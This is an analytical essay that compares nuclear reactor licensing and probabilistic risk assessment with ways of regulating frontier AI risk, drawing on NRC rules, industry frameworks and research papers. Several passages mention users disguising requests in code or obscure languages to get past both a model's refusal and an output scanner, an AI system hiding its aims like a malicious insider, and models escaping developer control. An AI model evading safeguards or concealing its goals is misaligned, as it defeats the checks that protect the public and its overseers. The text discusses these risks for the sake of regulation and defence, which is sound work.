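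The objection to functional containment is that a strong building protects people even when the designers have misunderstood how the fuel could fail. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted and the operators didn't recognise what was happening for hours, but the containment building still kept nearly all the dangerous material inside. Functional containment depends much more on the analysis being right, because the building is left out on the strength of a calculation that the fuel will stay cool, and it would be needed if that calculation were wrong.

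In a related demand, the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted Part 53 to bar applicants from relying solely on a design's "inherent" characteristics, such as a fuel's natural tolerance of heat, unless tests had shown these to be at least as reliable as engineered equipment. The NRC agreed that there should be limits, and pointed to the defence-in-depth requirement and the rule that applicants must demonstrate every feature they rely on. But analysis alone can count as a demonstration, so the final rule doesn't necessarily require the tests the group asked for. It does require computer codes to be qualified for the conditions in which applicants use them.

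The Breakthrough Institute objects that the ban on relying exclusively on one feature can force designers to add layers that hardly change the risk. That is probably true of a well-understood design. But if a design has no operating record, the extra layer protects against errors in the risk calculation, so the calculation is a poor guide to the layer's value.

An AI regulator would face a similar choice. If the criterion were that a model must not give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen, one developer might filter the model's answers, another might remove the relevant material from the training data, and a third might let only vetted laboratories use the full model. A performance criterion would allow any of these. The closest equivalent to the concrete building is control over access, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off a user, or everybody,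 without first understanding why the other safeguards failed, though it loses this ability if it publishes the weights.

### What brings an AI system under the rules

Regulators can easily tell whether a machine is a nuclear reactor, but it is harder to tell which AI systems need scrutiny. An AI regulator therefore first needs a trigger for identifying those systems, and then an acceptance criterion for deciding whether each one may go ahead. Lawmakers have focused mostly on triggers.

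The most common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. For an ordinary language model, the figure is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on about 8 trillion tokens is close to the EU threshold. Compute is an attractive trigger because a developer knows the figure before training starts and an outsider can check it against the hardware used.

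But the danger that a given amount of compute can produce keeps changing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth of the compute, and stay well below the threshold.

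Training compute, like core damage, looks like a general measure but assumes a particular design, so a compute threshold becomes even less reliable when the architecture changes. If a new learning method needs a hundredth of the compute, a system that uses it may fall outside the rules just when the record of older systems stops applying to it. A model that keeps learning after release has no final compute total to compare with the threshold. A large team of agents might do what no single agent could, even if each agent is below the threshold.

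*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, but advises against using it to decide what safeguards a model needs. The EU rule works somewhat like this. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The rule could still miss a capable model with a new architecture, which would probably fall below the threshold, because someone has to notice such a model before the Commission can designate it.

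Capability triggers depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, puts a model in its "High" category for biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. The definition does not refer to transformers or training runs, so it should still apply if the architecture changes.

The tests for a capability threshold may depend on the design even if the threshold does not. Evaluators have learned to draw out the abilities of today's models by giving them tools, prompting them well and reading their written reasoning. They may not yet know how to do this with an unfamiliar design, so they could miss an ability and mistake a low score for a real lack of it. A system that learns in use could also cross the threshold after passing the test.

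An outcome trigger refers to the harm itself. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This type of trigger holds up best as technology changes, because it applies to any system design. It is also the hardest to apply in advance. Nobody can directly measure how many deaths a new model would cause, so the developer needs a theory of how the model's abilities would lead to harm, and the regulator must again judge an analysis.

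A sensible regulator would probably use training compute to decide which developers to question, capability to decide how closely to examine a system, and outcomes to decide what counts as acceptable. It would also need to require developers to report any system whose design or way of learning is new, regardless of what it cost to train.

### Numbers for acceptable AI risk

California's law defines a catastrophe but sets no limit on how likely one may be. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests such a limit for industrial plants in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable, it suggests, if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

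In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider whether AI developers should adopt limits of that kind. They favor such limits in principle, because a limit on risk applies directly to what society cares about, but they doubt that anyone can yet estimate AI risk well enough to base a release decision on the estimate. So they recommend that developers set a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then make their decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities.

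An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to tell whether a model meets a limit on risk. Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model helps somebody carry out a mass-casualty attack. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get such help and safeguards stop 99 per cent of them. Ten get through, so each may have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. If the safeguards stop only 90 per cent, 100 get through, and each may have at most about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Testers can measure how often the safeguards work against known methods, but nobody knows how many people will try or how likely those who get through are to succeed. Estimates of either number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

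In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues propose putting the burden of proof on the developer. Anyone who builds or releases a high-risk AI system would first have to present a case that its risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. The case would draw on evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and would also cover the organisation's information security, safety culture and readiness for an emergency.

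This is close to what Part 53 requires of a reactor developer, but the regulator would still need to choose the thresholds. A novel architecture would also weaken several kinds of evidence at once, because methods for interpreting a model's internals, and much of what people know about the effects of training, come from older designs. The proposal would then work as a ban until researchers understood the new architecture well enough to supply the evidence. Supporters may see that as its purpose, while opponents will say that a standard nobody can meet isn't really a safety standard.

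Existing practice is less demanding. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign write their own acceptance criteria. For each major systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, mostly in terms of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must explain why the risk at a given tier would be acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold back the model if the risk is not acceptable. The Code gives no figures for the tiers, the acceptable level of risk, or the safety margin.

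OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own frameworks similarly set fairly concrete capability thresholds but leave the amount of risk that may remain to judgement. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model in the High category. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists critical capability levels and has the company's own governance bodies decide whether the case for release is adequate. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, whereas a reactor owner cannot raise its own dose limit because a competitor did.

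### A common unit, and who chooses the limit

Part 53 can apply the same safety criteria to reactors that use sodium, helium or molten salt because all of them endanger the public mainly through ionising radiation. The NRC calls its effects "the common hazard from any commercial nuclear plant". Instruments can measure radiation dose, and physics relates it to the amount of material released. Dose doesn't cover every harm, so Part 53 needs a separate provision for the chemical hazards of nuclear material, and there is still no separate safety goal for land contamination.

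AI has no equivalent unit of harm. Deaths are a natural unit for pathogens, and money is a tolerable one for most cyberattacks. Neither is much use for measuring the danger from a model that manipulates voters, or one that escapes its developer's control and hasn't yet hurt anybody. The EU Code lists all four of these dangers but doesn't add them up. Harm from AI is also harder to attribute. Radioactive material at the fence came from the plant, but someone who used a model to plan an attack might have managed without it, so testers have to estimate how much difference the model made.

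Technology-neutral criteria for AI may still be possible, but each kind of harm would need its own. For some harms, nobody can measure the outcome, so the criterion would be a capability threshold instead. A developer could then meet every criterion without anyone examining the total risk.

The 0.1 per cent comparison would also be hard to borrow because the NRC's goal for prompt deaths protects the few people who live near a plant, whereas a widely used AI model could affect everyone. An individual risk limit of 5 in 10 million a year would allow 170 deaths a year across the US population of about 340 million. It would also allow a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone in the country. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but few people would regard them as equally bad. Under the advisory committee's 1980 formula, the second would count about 50 times as heavily as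 170 separate deaths, and someone who cares about the survival of the society might think even that too little.

Engineers cannot settle what the weight should be. The NRC history calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task". For reactors, Congress gave the task to a commission whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The commission published its goals in draft and changed them after years of argument. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds for AI, and Wasil and colleagues assume a regulator will set them.

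At present, AI developers mostly set their own risk thresholds. Part 53 also lets reactor applicants propose their own measures of risk, but they must meet a fixed dose limit, can use existing public health objectives instead, and need the NRC's agreement before using their own measure. An AI developer has a commercial interest in where its threshold is set, and most of the people who would bear the risk are not its customers.

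## Analysing the accidents a licence must cover

Once a regulator has set a limit on harm, an applicant has to work out what could go wrong with its design and whether the resulting harm would exceed that limit. Owners of water-cooled reactors can start from a list of accidents that engineers compiled over decades, such as a large pipe break or the loss of outside power. A company with a new kind of reactor has to make its own list, and the regulator has to decide whether the list is good enough.

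Regulators call the entries on this list licensing basis events. Under Part 53, in the Code of Federal Regulations, each one is an event sequence that begins with an initiating event, which is the first failure or disturbance. The sequence continues through the successes and failures of equipment and operators, and ends in a defined state such as a safe shutdown or a release of radioactive material. For example, a pump might stop (the initiating event), its backup might not start, and the fuel might overheat.

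### How reactor engineers choose the events

The main US method for reactors that don't use water comes from NEI 18-04, a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI published the original version, *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), in April and a revision in August. NRC staff endorsed the revision as one acceptable method, with no significant exceptions, in *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020). The NRC later based much of its draft of Part 53 on the same method, according to its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

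In an example with invented numbers, a sodium-cooled reactor has a main coolant pump, a backup pump, and a channel where air rises past the vessel and removes heat without power.

The engineers first look for initiating events. They can work forwards, from how each component might fail to what would follow, or backwards, from a release of radioactive material to its possible causes. Under a draft NRC guide, the search must cover every radioactive source at the plant, every internal and external hazard, and every operating state. This matters because a release can start outside the core. In a molten-salt reactor, radioactive gases leave the liquid fuel and collect in a separate system, which could leak. A plant can also be more vulnerable during maintenance than at full power.

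Suppose one initiating event is the main pump stopping. The engineers draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety function can work or fail. The first branch is whether the backup pump starts. If it doesn't, the next is whether the rising air removes enough heat. To estimate how often the backup pump fails, they draw a fault tree, which works back from the failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, such as a dead battery or a valve that someone left shut.

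Suppose the main pump stops once in ten years, the backup fails one time in 100, and the air cooling fails one time in 1,000. About once in ten years, the main pump stops and the backup takes over. About once in 1,000 years, both pumps fail but the air cooling works. All three fail about once in a million years. Where such probabilities come from, and how accurate they have been, is a separate problem. The engineers also estimate how much radioactive material each sequence would release and what dose it would give a person at the site boundary. Doing this for the whole plant is called a probabilistic risk assessment.

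The engineers then sort the sequences into bands by frequency. They use boundaries that *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events* (Fleming, Wallace and Afzali, 2018) described while the method was still under development. The frequencies are for a whole plant, so several reactors on one site are counted together.

| Band in NEI 18-04 | Frequency per plant-year | Nearest term in Part 53 | Target dose at the site boundary |
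|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more | Anticipated event sequence | 1 rem or less |
| Design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Unlikely event sequence | 1 rem, rising to 25 rem for the rarest |
| Beyond design basis event | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | Very unlikely event sequence | 25 rem, rising to 750 rem for the rarest |

Part 53 includes the categories but sets no numerical boundaries for them. It describes unlikely sequences only as "infrequent rather than rare", so an applicant can use the industry's boundaries or argue for others.

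The doses in the table come from the frequency–consequence target, a line on a chart of frequency against dose. The rarer a sequence is, the larger the target dose. In the sodium example, the target is 1 rem if the backup pump takes over, about 5 rem if only the air cooling works, and about 480 rem if everything fails. A dose of 750 rem would kill most people who didn't get treatment, and a sequence that caused it at a frequency of 5 in 10 million a year would roughly match the NRC's safety goal for prompt deaths. Sequences close to the line get more attention, but the line isn't a strict pass mark.

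An applicant could try to cheat this chart by splitting one accident into ten slightly different ones, each ten times rarer and therefore allowed a larger dose. To prevent this, the method groups similar sequences into families, and Part 53's definition of an event sequence likewise covers many variations with similar results. The applicant must also add up the risk from all the sequences and compare the total with separate targets. Sequences rarer than 5 in 10 million a year stay in the assessment, where engineers check that a slightly worse event wouldn't suddenly do far more harm.

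### Design-basis accidents and defence in depth

All of this depends on the frequencies being roughly right, but design-basis accidents provide a check that depends on them much less. The applicant takes sequences from the middle band and assumes that only safety-related equipment, which meets the strictest quality rules, is available. Suppose the realistic analysis of the double pump failure included an ordinary ventilation filter that catches some of the escaping material. For the design-basis accident, the applicant leaves out the filter, makes the other assumptions pessimistic, and must still show that the dose stays within the 25 rem limit.

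*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of check deterministic analysis, because it tests a plant against a short list of severe accidents and gives a pass or a fail. Regulators came to want probabilistic analysis as well, especially after Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with deterministic analysis.

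The last step is to judge whether the design has defence in depth, meaning several independent safety barriers, so that no single failure leads to serious harm. Part 53 requires these barriers to compensate for uncertainties, including gaps in knowledge and in computer models. Under NEI 18-04, a panel from different disciplines reviews the whole design and checks whether it relies too heavily on one feature or assumption. If it does, the designers add or strengthen a barrier and repeat the analysis.

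Separate safety barriers may not fail independently. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, so only a low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. Multiplying the four mechanisms' small failure probabilities together would have given far too low an estimate of the danger, because one accident defeated three of the mechanisms.

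### The completeness problem

A probabilistic risk assessment adds up the risks of the accident sequences on its list, so its total leaves out the risk from any sequence that nobody thought of. No one can show that the list contains every important sequence, which engineers call the completeness problem.

An operating record has the advantage of including accidents that nobody predicted. By the rule of three, 1,000 reactor-years without core damage show that the rate from all causes together is probably below 3 in 1,000 a year. That limit is much weaker than a calculated figure of 1 in a million, but it also covers accidents the analysis failed to list. A new design has only the calculated figure, which leaves those accidents out.

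In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the sealing material, and the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. The operators kept the core cool by other means. The plant had several cooling systems, but their cables ran close together, and an analyst who studied only the pumps and valves would have thought the systems were independent.

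While the NRC was drafting Part 53, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advised that designers of new reactors should search for hazards and accidents from scratch. The committee was concerned that designers who start from the list of light-water reactor accidents will tend to add and delete entries instead of asking what the new reactor can do. For example, if a light-water reactor loses its water, the chain reaction slows down, because it depends on the water to slow the neutrons. In some sodium-cooled reactors, a bubble in the middle of the core can speed the chain reaction up. A designer who only adapted the old list might treat the bubble as a cooling problem and miss this effect.

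Starting with a blank sheet is good advice, but a team can still only list the accidents it imagines. Checking older lists afterwards can reveal familiar accidents the team forgot. The team still can't tell from this process when its search is complete, so design-basis accidents and defence in depth are needed even when the calculated risk is tiny.

### Why the NRC turned down Oklo

An applicant may think its design is so safe that it needs to analyse only a few accidents. In March 2020 the Californian company Oklo applied for a licence to build and run the Aurora, a reactor in Idaho that would produce about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. Its thermal output would be about 4 megawatts, less than a 700th of a large plant's, so it would contain far less radioactive material.

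Oklo proposed to analyse a single "maximum credible accident" that would be at least as bad as anything else that could plausibly happen. This can be a sensible shortcut, because if the worst credible accident harms nobody, the frequencies of the milder ones hardly matter. But the applicant has to look at the other accidents to show that the chosen one is the worst.

The NRC denied the application in January 2022, saying that Oklo had left significant gaps in its description of the reactor's potential accidents and in its classification of safety systems and components. The gaps are related because an applicant can't say which equipment is essential for safety until it knows which accidents that equipment has to stop. The NRC hadn't found the reactor dangerous, and Oklo could apply again.

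A small radioactive inventory limits the harm an accident can do, so Oklo could reasonably expect a simpler review than a large plant would get. But the NRC still needed to see how the company had chosen its worst case. An AI developer would also have to show how it chose its worst case if it argued that a model was too weak, or too closely supervised, to do serious damage.

### Bringing the method to AI

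For an AI system, an initiating event might be a user asking for help with an attack, an agent misreading an instruction, or a thief copying the model's weights. The barriers might be the model's training to refuse, a scanner that checks its answers, and a person who approves risky actions. The sequence ends in harm or a safe outcome.

But the search for initiating events has to be wider than it is for a reactor. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) separates hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Most reactor accidents are of the first kind, because equipment or a person fails to do a job. A model that writes an excellent phishing email for a criminal has no broken part, so an engineer who asked only how each component could fail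 would miss this hazard.

Wisakanto and colleagues organise the search for possible harms around the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors imagine each item at the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then trace paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system, much as reactor engineers do with event trees and fault trees.

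To estimate how likely a path is, the assessors break it into steps. In a simplified case:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it)

Each probability has to apply to the cases that got through the previous step. Assessors use test evidence to estimate the probability at the relevant step. If testers bypassed a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, for example, the assessors would treat that as partial evidence and consider how closely the test resembled real use.

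Since nobody has precise figures for most steps, Wisakanto and colleagues use nine bands of likelihood, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and six levels of severity. A table gives a risk level from 0 to 9 for each combination. Assessors must record their assumptions and evidence, and if a team still disagrees after discussion, it uses the highest well-supported estimate.

Unlike the reactor guide, the method doesn't add up the risks of separate scenarios. Its summary reports the highest risk level among them, which keeps an average from hiding a dangerous one. But ten scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same catastrophe, together carry a chance of about 1 in 100, and the highest single level wouldn't show this. A careful reader could notice the problem because the workbook counts the scenarios in each band. A licensing authority would still do better to require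 applicants to estimate the total risk, as reactor applicants must, even if the estimate is rough.

Touzet and colleagues agree that scenarios and estimates should be used together, and complain that AI developers mostly measure capabilities instead. A score on a hacking test is weak evidence of who will attack, what they will attack, or how much damage will follow, so it should inform a risk estimate rather than replace one. They suggest that developers could model the risks, independent experts could audit the risk models, and regulators could compare the results with limits set in advance.

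They also surveyed five industries and found that all combined probabilistic with deterministic analysis, in very different proportions. The US Navy's submarine safety programme requires observations, measurements or tests for certification, and doesn't accept probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them. A regulator who distrusts the probabilities in AI risk models could reasonably do the same, and require developers to demonstrate that their safeguards withstand certain attacks.

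Touzet and colleagues doubt that a deterministic analysis of advanced AI is possible yet, because it needs a stable list of accidents and they think a fixed list is unworkable. The systems have too many uses, may develop unexpected abilities, and can find ways around safety rules. Nobody can safely test some of the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control. The researchers call for work on provably safe AI systems and argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero.

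That last standard goes beyond what the nuclear industry achieves. Passing a design-basis accident analysis shows that a reactor can survive the accidents analysed, and the industry accepts that worse ones remain possible. An AI regulator could use a list of accidents in the same limited way. It might require a developer to assume that a user has talked the model out of refusing, and to show that the remaining safeguards would keep that user from causing serious harm. The regulator would have good reason to withhold a licence if the model failed any such test, though passing them all wouldn't prove it safe.

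The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers that sign it to do some scenario analysis. They must identify systemic risks, write scenarios for each one, model how it could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The methods must be at least state of the art, but the estimates may be numerical or verbal, and developers decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. The Code has no equivalent of the frequency bands or the target line. Two developers could therefore both comply and still produce analyses that nobody can compare.

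### A worked example with two safeguards

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 attempts a year to get a model's help with a serious crime. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, and this refusal fails once in 1,000 attempts. A separate scanner checks the model's answers and misses one harmful answer in 10. If the two safeguards fail independently, the number of harmful answers that reach a user each year is

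1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.1

or about one every ten years.

The developer may have measured the scanner's miss rate only on ordinary harmful answers. In use, the scanner checks answers to requests that got past the model's refusal, perhaps because the user asked for everything in a code or an obscure language. The same trick may hide the answer from the scanner. If it always does, the two safeguards fail together and the figure is 1 harmful answer a year instead of 0.1. If the scanner misses half of these answers, the figure is 0.5.

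The estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even though both measured failure rates are correct. The developer can fix this by testing the scanner on requests that the model has already failed to refuse. This is probably one of the more useful methods a regulator could borrow from reactor analysis, because it needs no new theory and can be done before release. Wisakanto and colleagues leave a related problem, failures that affect several AI systems at once, to later research.

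Even 0.1 a year is a high frequency by reactor standards. It would fall in the band for events that engineers expect during a plant's life, where the target allows only a small dose. If the harm were severe enough that society would accept it only once in 10,000 years, the developer would have to cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. A third safeguard that failed once in 1,000 times would achieve this, but only if it were independent of the other two.

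### When somebody is trying to cause the accident

The example assumes that each of the 1,000 attempts has the same, independent chance of success, but attackers learn from their failures, as Touzet and colleagues point out, and can share what works. If someone posted a disguise that defeats both safeguards, all 1,000 attempts might succeed, which would raise the figure from 0.1 a year to 1,000.

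An average over scenarios is a fair summary of accidents but a poor one of attacks, because attackers also choose their route. Suppose there are ten ways to get round a system's safeguards, nine of which work once in 10,000 tries and one of which works once in 10. An attacker who picked a route at random would succeed about 1 per cent of the time, while one who knew the weak route would succeed 10 per cent of the time. Blocking the other nine routes completely would not lower the second attacker's chance of success.

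Nuclear regulators mostly leave deliberate attacks out of accident frequencies. Instead, they use a "design basis threat", which describes an attacker that a plant must be able to defeat. The details are secret, but the public part of the US description includes well-trained people who are willing to kill and die, and who may have an insider's help and use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. The plant's owner doesn't have to estimate how often such a group will attack, but must show that the guards and barriers would stop it. The NRC has long tested this with mock attacks.

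This is a closer parallel to AI misuse than the frequency–consequence chart. A regulator could describe a few attackers, such as a novice with a month to spend, a skilled criminal group, or a dishonest employee of the developer. The developer would then have to show that expert testers with the same time and resources as each attacker couldn't achieve that attacker's goal. The insider may also be a useful model for an AI system that hides its aims, since both have legitimate access and may know how the safeguards work.

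The description would need frequent revision, because attackers' own AI tools will improve each year. Attacking an AI system is also easier than physically attacking a power station, because attackers can work from anywhere, try thousands of times at little cost, and practise in private if they have a copy of the weights.

A regulator would also have to decide which attackers a developer is responsible for guarding against. Under Part 53, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor owner needn't provide measures specifically against attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. Defending the country is the government's job. An AI regulator would have to decide whether developers are similarly exempt from guarding against theft of model weights by foreign intelligence services. If they were, somebody in government would have to do it, because the thieves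 would get a model without any of the safeguards that the licence had required.

### Capabilities that nobody listed

The completeness problem is worse for AI than for reactors. However badly a reactor fails, it can't release more radioactive material than it contains, so engineers can calculate an upper limit on the harm even if they have missed some of the ways it could fail. Nobody knows how to calculate an equivalent limit from a model's weights. Wisakanto and colleagues draw a similar contrast with rockets, whose failures stay within understood limits, and concede that their method can't fully deal with risks nobody has foreseen.

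The list of capabilities also goes out of date quickly. Part 53 requires a reactor's owner to update its risk assessment at least every five years. An AI developer may bring out several models in that time, and each could have abilities that the last one lacked. Customers add to the problem by connecting a model to tools its developer never considered. If a model that could only answer questions is given access to a company's payment system, for example, the set of initiating events changes.

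The ACRS's advice seems right for a new AI architecture too. A developer that reran the misuse tests from its previous model might report that nothing had got worse, but it would learn little about the new system's new abilities. Working backwards from harms is more promising, because the steps needed to steal money or disable a power grid don't depend much on which kind of AI is helping. The developer can go through those steps and test whether the new system makes any of them easier. This would still miss kinds of harm nobody had imagined.

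Where the list of accidents is doubtful, a regulator can limit what the system can reach. A model that can't send messages, move money or run programs outside a closed environment can't do those kinds of damage directly, whatever abilities it turns out to have. Similarly, a reactor with little radioactive material can't release much. These limits would have to be conditions of the licence, and before relaxing any of them the developer would have to analyse the accidents that became possible. Limits on access protect much less against harmful information. If a closed system can give a user the recipe for a pathogen, the harm happens elsewhere, and the developer has no further barrier to stop it.

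## Expert estimates of rare failures and how they fared

Every branch of an event tree needs a probability. Engineers can estimate the probability that a pump fails by counting pump failures at existing plants. They can't count how often molten fuel breaks out of a containment building, because that has hardly ever happened, and a new design may lack failure data even for its pumps. Risk analysts then ask experts to estimate the probability. People who study AI risk have started doing the same, with even less data.

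### How the NRC asked its experts

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 relied heavily on expert opinion, and critics later wanted clearer rules for collecting it. The usual model for collecting it well is the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), or NUREG-1150, a study of five US plants. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles behind that study's method, including choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases, and documenting the results in full.

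The analysts first picked the questions that mattered most to the total risk and that existing data couldn't settle. They gave each panel of specialists the evidence and some practice in stating probabilities, because untrained people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The specialists discussed the evidence together but answered separately, which reduced the influence of senior or stubborn colleagues. Each specialist gave a range of possible values with a probability for each, and the analysts averaged the answers with equal weight.

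The choice of panel can greatly change the combined estimate. Suppose three experts put the chance of some failure at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Their average is about 1 in 27, which mostly reflects the most worried expert. Without that expert, the average would be about 1 in 180.

According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the new process also allowed a comprehensive uncertainty analysis, which the 1975 study had lacked. For accidents that begin inside the Surry plant in Virginia, the mean estimate was about one core damage event in 25,000 years, with a 90 per cent range from about one in 8,000 years to one in 150,000 years. The range showed readers how unsure the analysts were, but it covered only the uncertainties they had thought to include.

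The NRC still needs expert judgement for plants that have run for decades. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* describes a shorter elicitation procedure for NRC staff who must judge how serious a fault or mistake was but have too little operating data to calculate it.

### Asking experts about AI

The best-known AI study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if language models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

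The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if models had those abilities. With compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on the models, the median fell back to about 0.4 per cent. These conditional questions are useful to a regulator because they tie the estimate to something testers can measure and to steps a government could take.

But nobody will find out soon whether 0.3 or 1.5 per cent was closer, because even ten years without such an epidemic would be only slight evidence for the lower figure. The chance of ten such years is 97 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent.

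SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has developed risk models that are closer to a reactor risk assessment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents models of nine attack scenarios, which the researchers chose and refined with four cybersecurity experts. For each scenario, they first used threat intelligence and past attacks to estimate the risk with little or no AI use, and had an expert review the figures. They then estimated uplift, or how much AI would change each factor in the model, by linking the factors to measurable indicators of AI ability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had already used expert elicitation to link benchmark scores to risk.

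Nine experts estimated the uplift for one scenario in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers, and answer again. Because this is a lot of work for one scenario, the researchers also experimented with language models as estimators. One human expert checked all the resulting values for implausible ones.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops the idea of using language models for the whole panel. It cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. Simulated panels suit AI because they are cheap enough to rerun for every new model. However, ten simulated experts that run on one language model have all learned from the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence, much as agreement between separately written programs was in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

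Another 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 international experts to prioritize AI risks, which is easier than estimating how often a failure will occur.

### Core damage, predicted and observed

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where such estimates can be compared with a long operating record. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

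The result depends on which accidents one counts. The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing at least that many accidents if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the NRC's benchmark.

| What is counted | Accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance at the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every damaged reactor | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 per cent |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 32 per cent |
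| Fukushima as one, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 59 per cent |
| United States only (about 5,000 reactor-years) | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 39 per cent |

The 5 per cent in the first row treats the five meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami caused three of them. Counting Fukushima once corrects this, but it ignores that people living near a plant with three damaged reactors face three releases. Leaving out Chernobyl is reasonable when judging Western plants, because its design was quite different and it lacked a Western-style containment. Some critics instead add early plants where part of the fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

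Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, acknowledge the dispute over Fukushima but say that, even on conservative assumptions, catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. That claim looks too strong for the American estimates of older plants. The 1975 study predicted about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and the worldwide rate in the first row is five times higher, which is bad but less than one order of magnitude.

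Estimates for newer designs are much further below the historical accident rate, but the accident record doesn't refute them. Areva, a French manufacturer, told a British regulator that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years. If every reactor in the world had been that safe, even one accident so far would have been very surprising. But the accidents happened in older plants, for which nobody had made that claim, and the new designs have run for too short a time to test it.

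### The Boeing 787 batteries

Aircraft makers also calculate failure rates before an aircraft enters service, and in their industry a bad estimate can become apparent quickly. The Boeing 787 was the first airliner to use large lithium-ion batteries as its main and auxiliary power batteries. In January 2013, one of them caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how maintenance workers saw smoke and two separate flames. Nine days after the fire, a battery overheated on another 787 during a flight in Japan.

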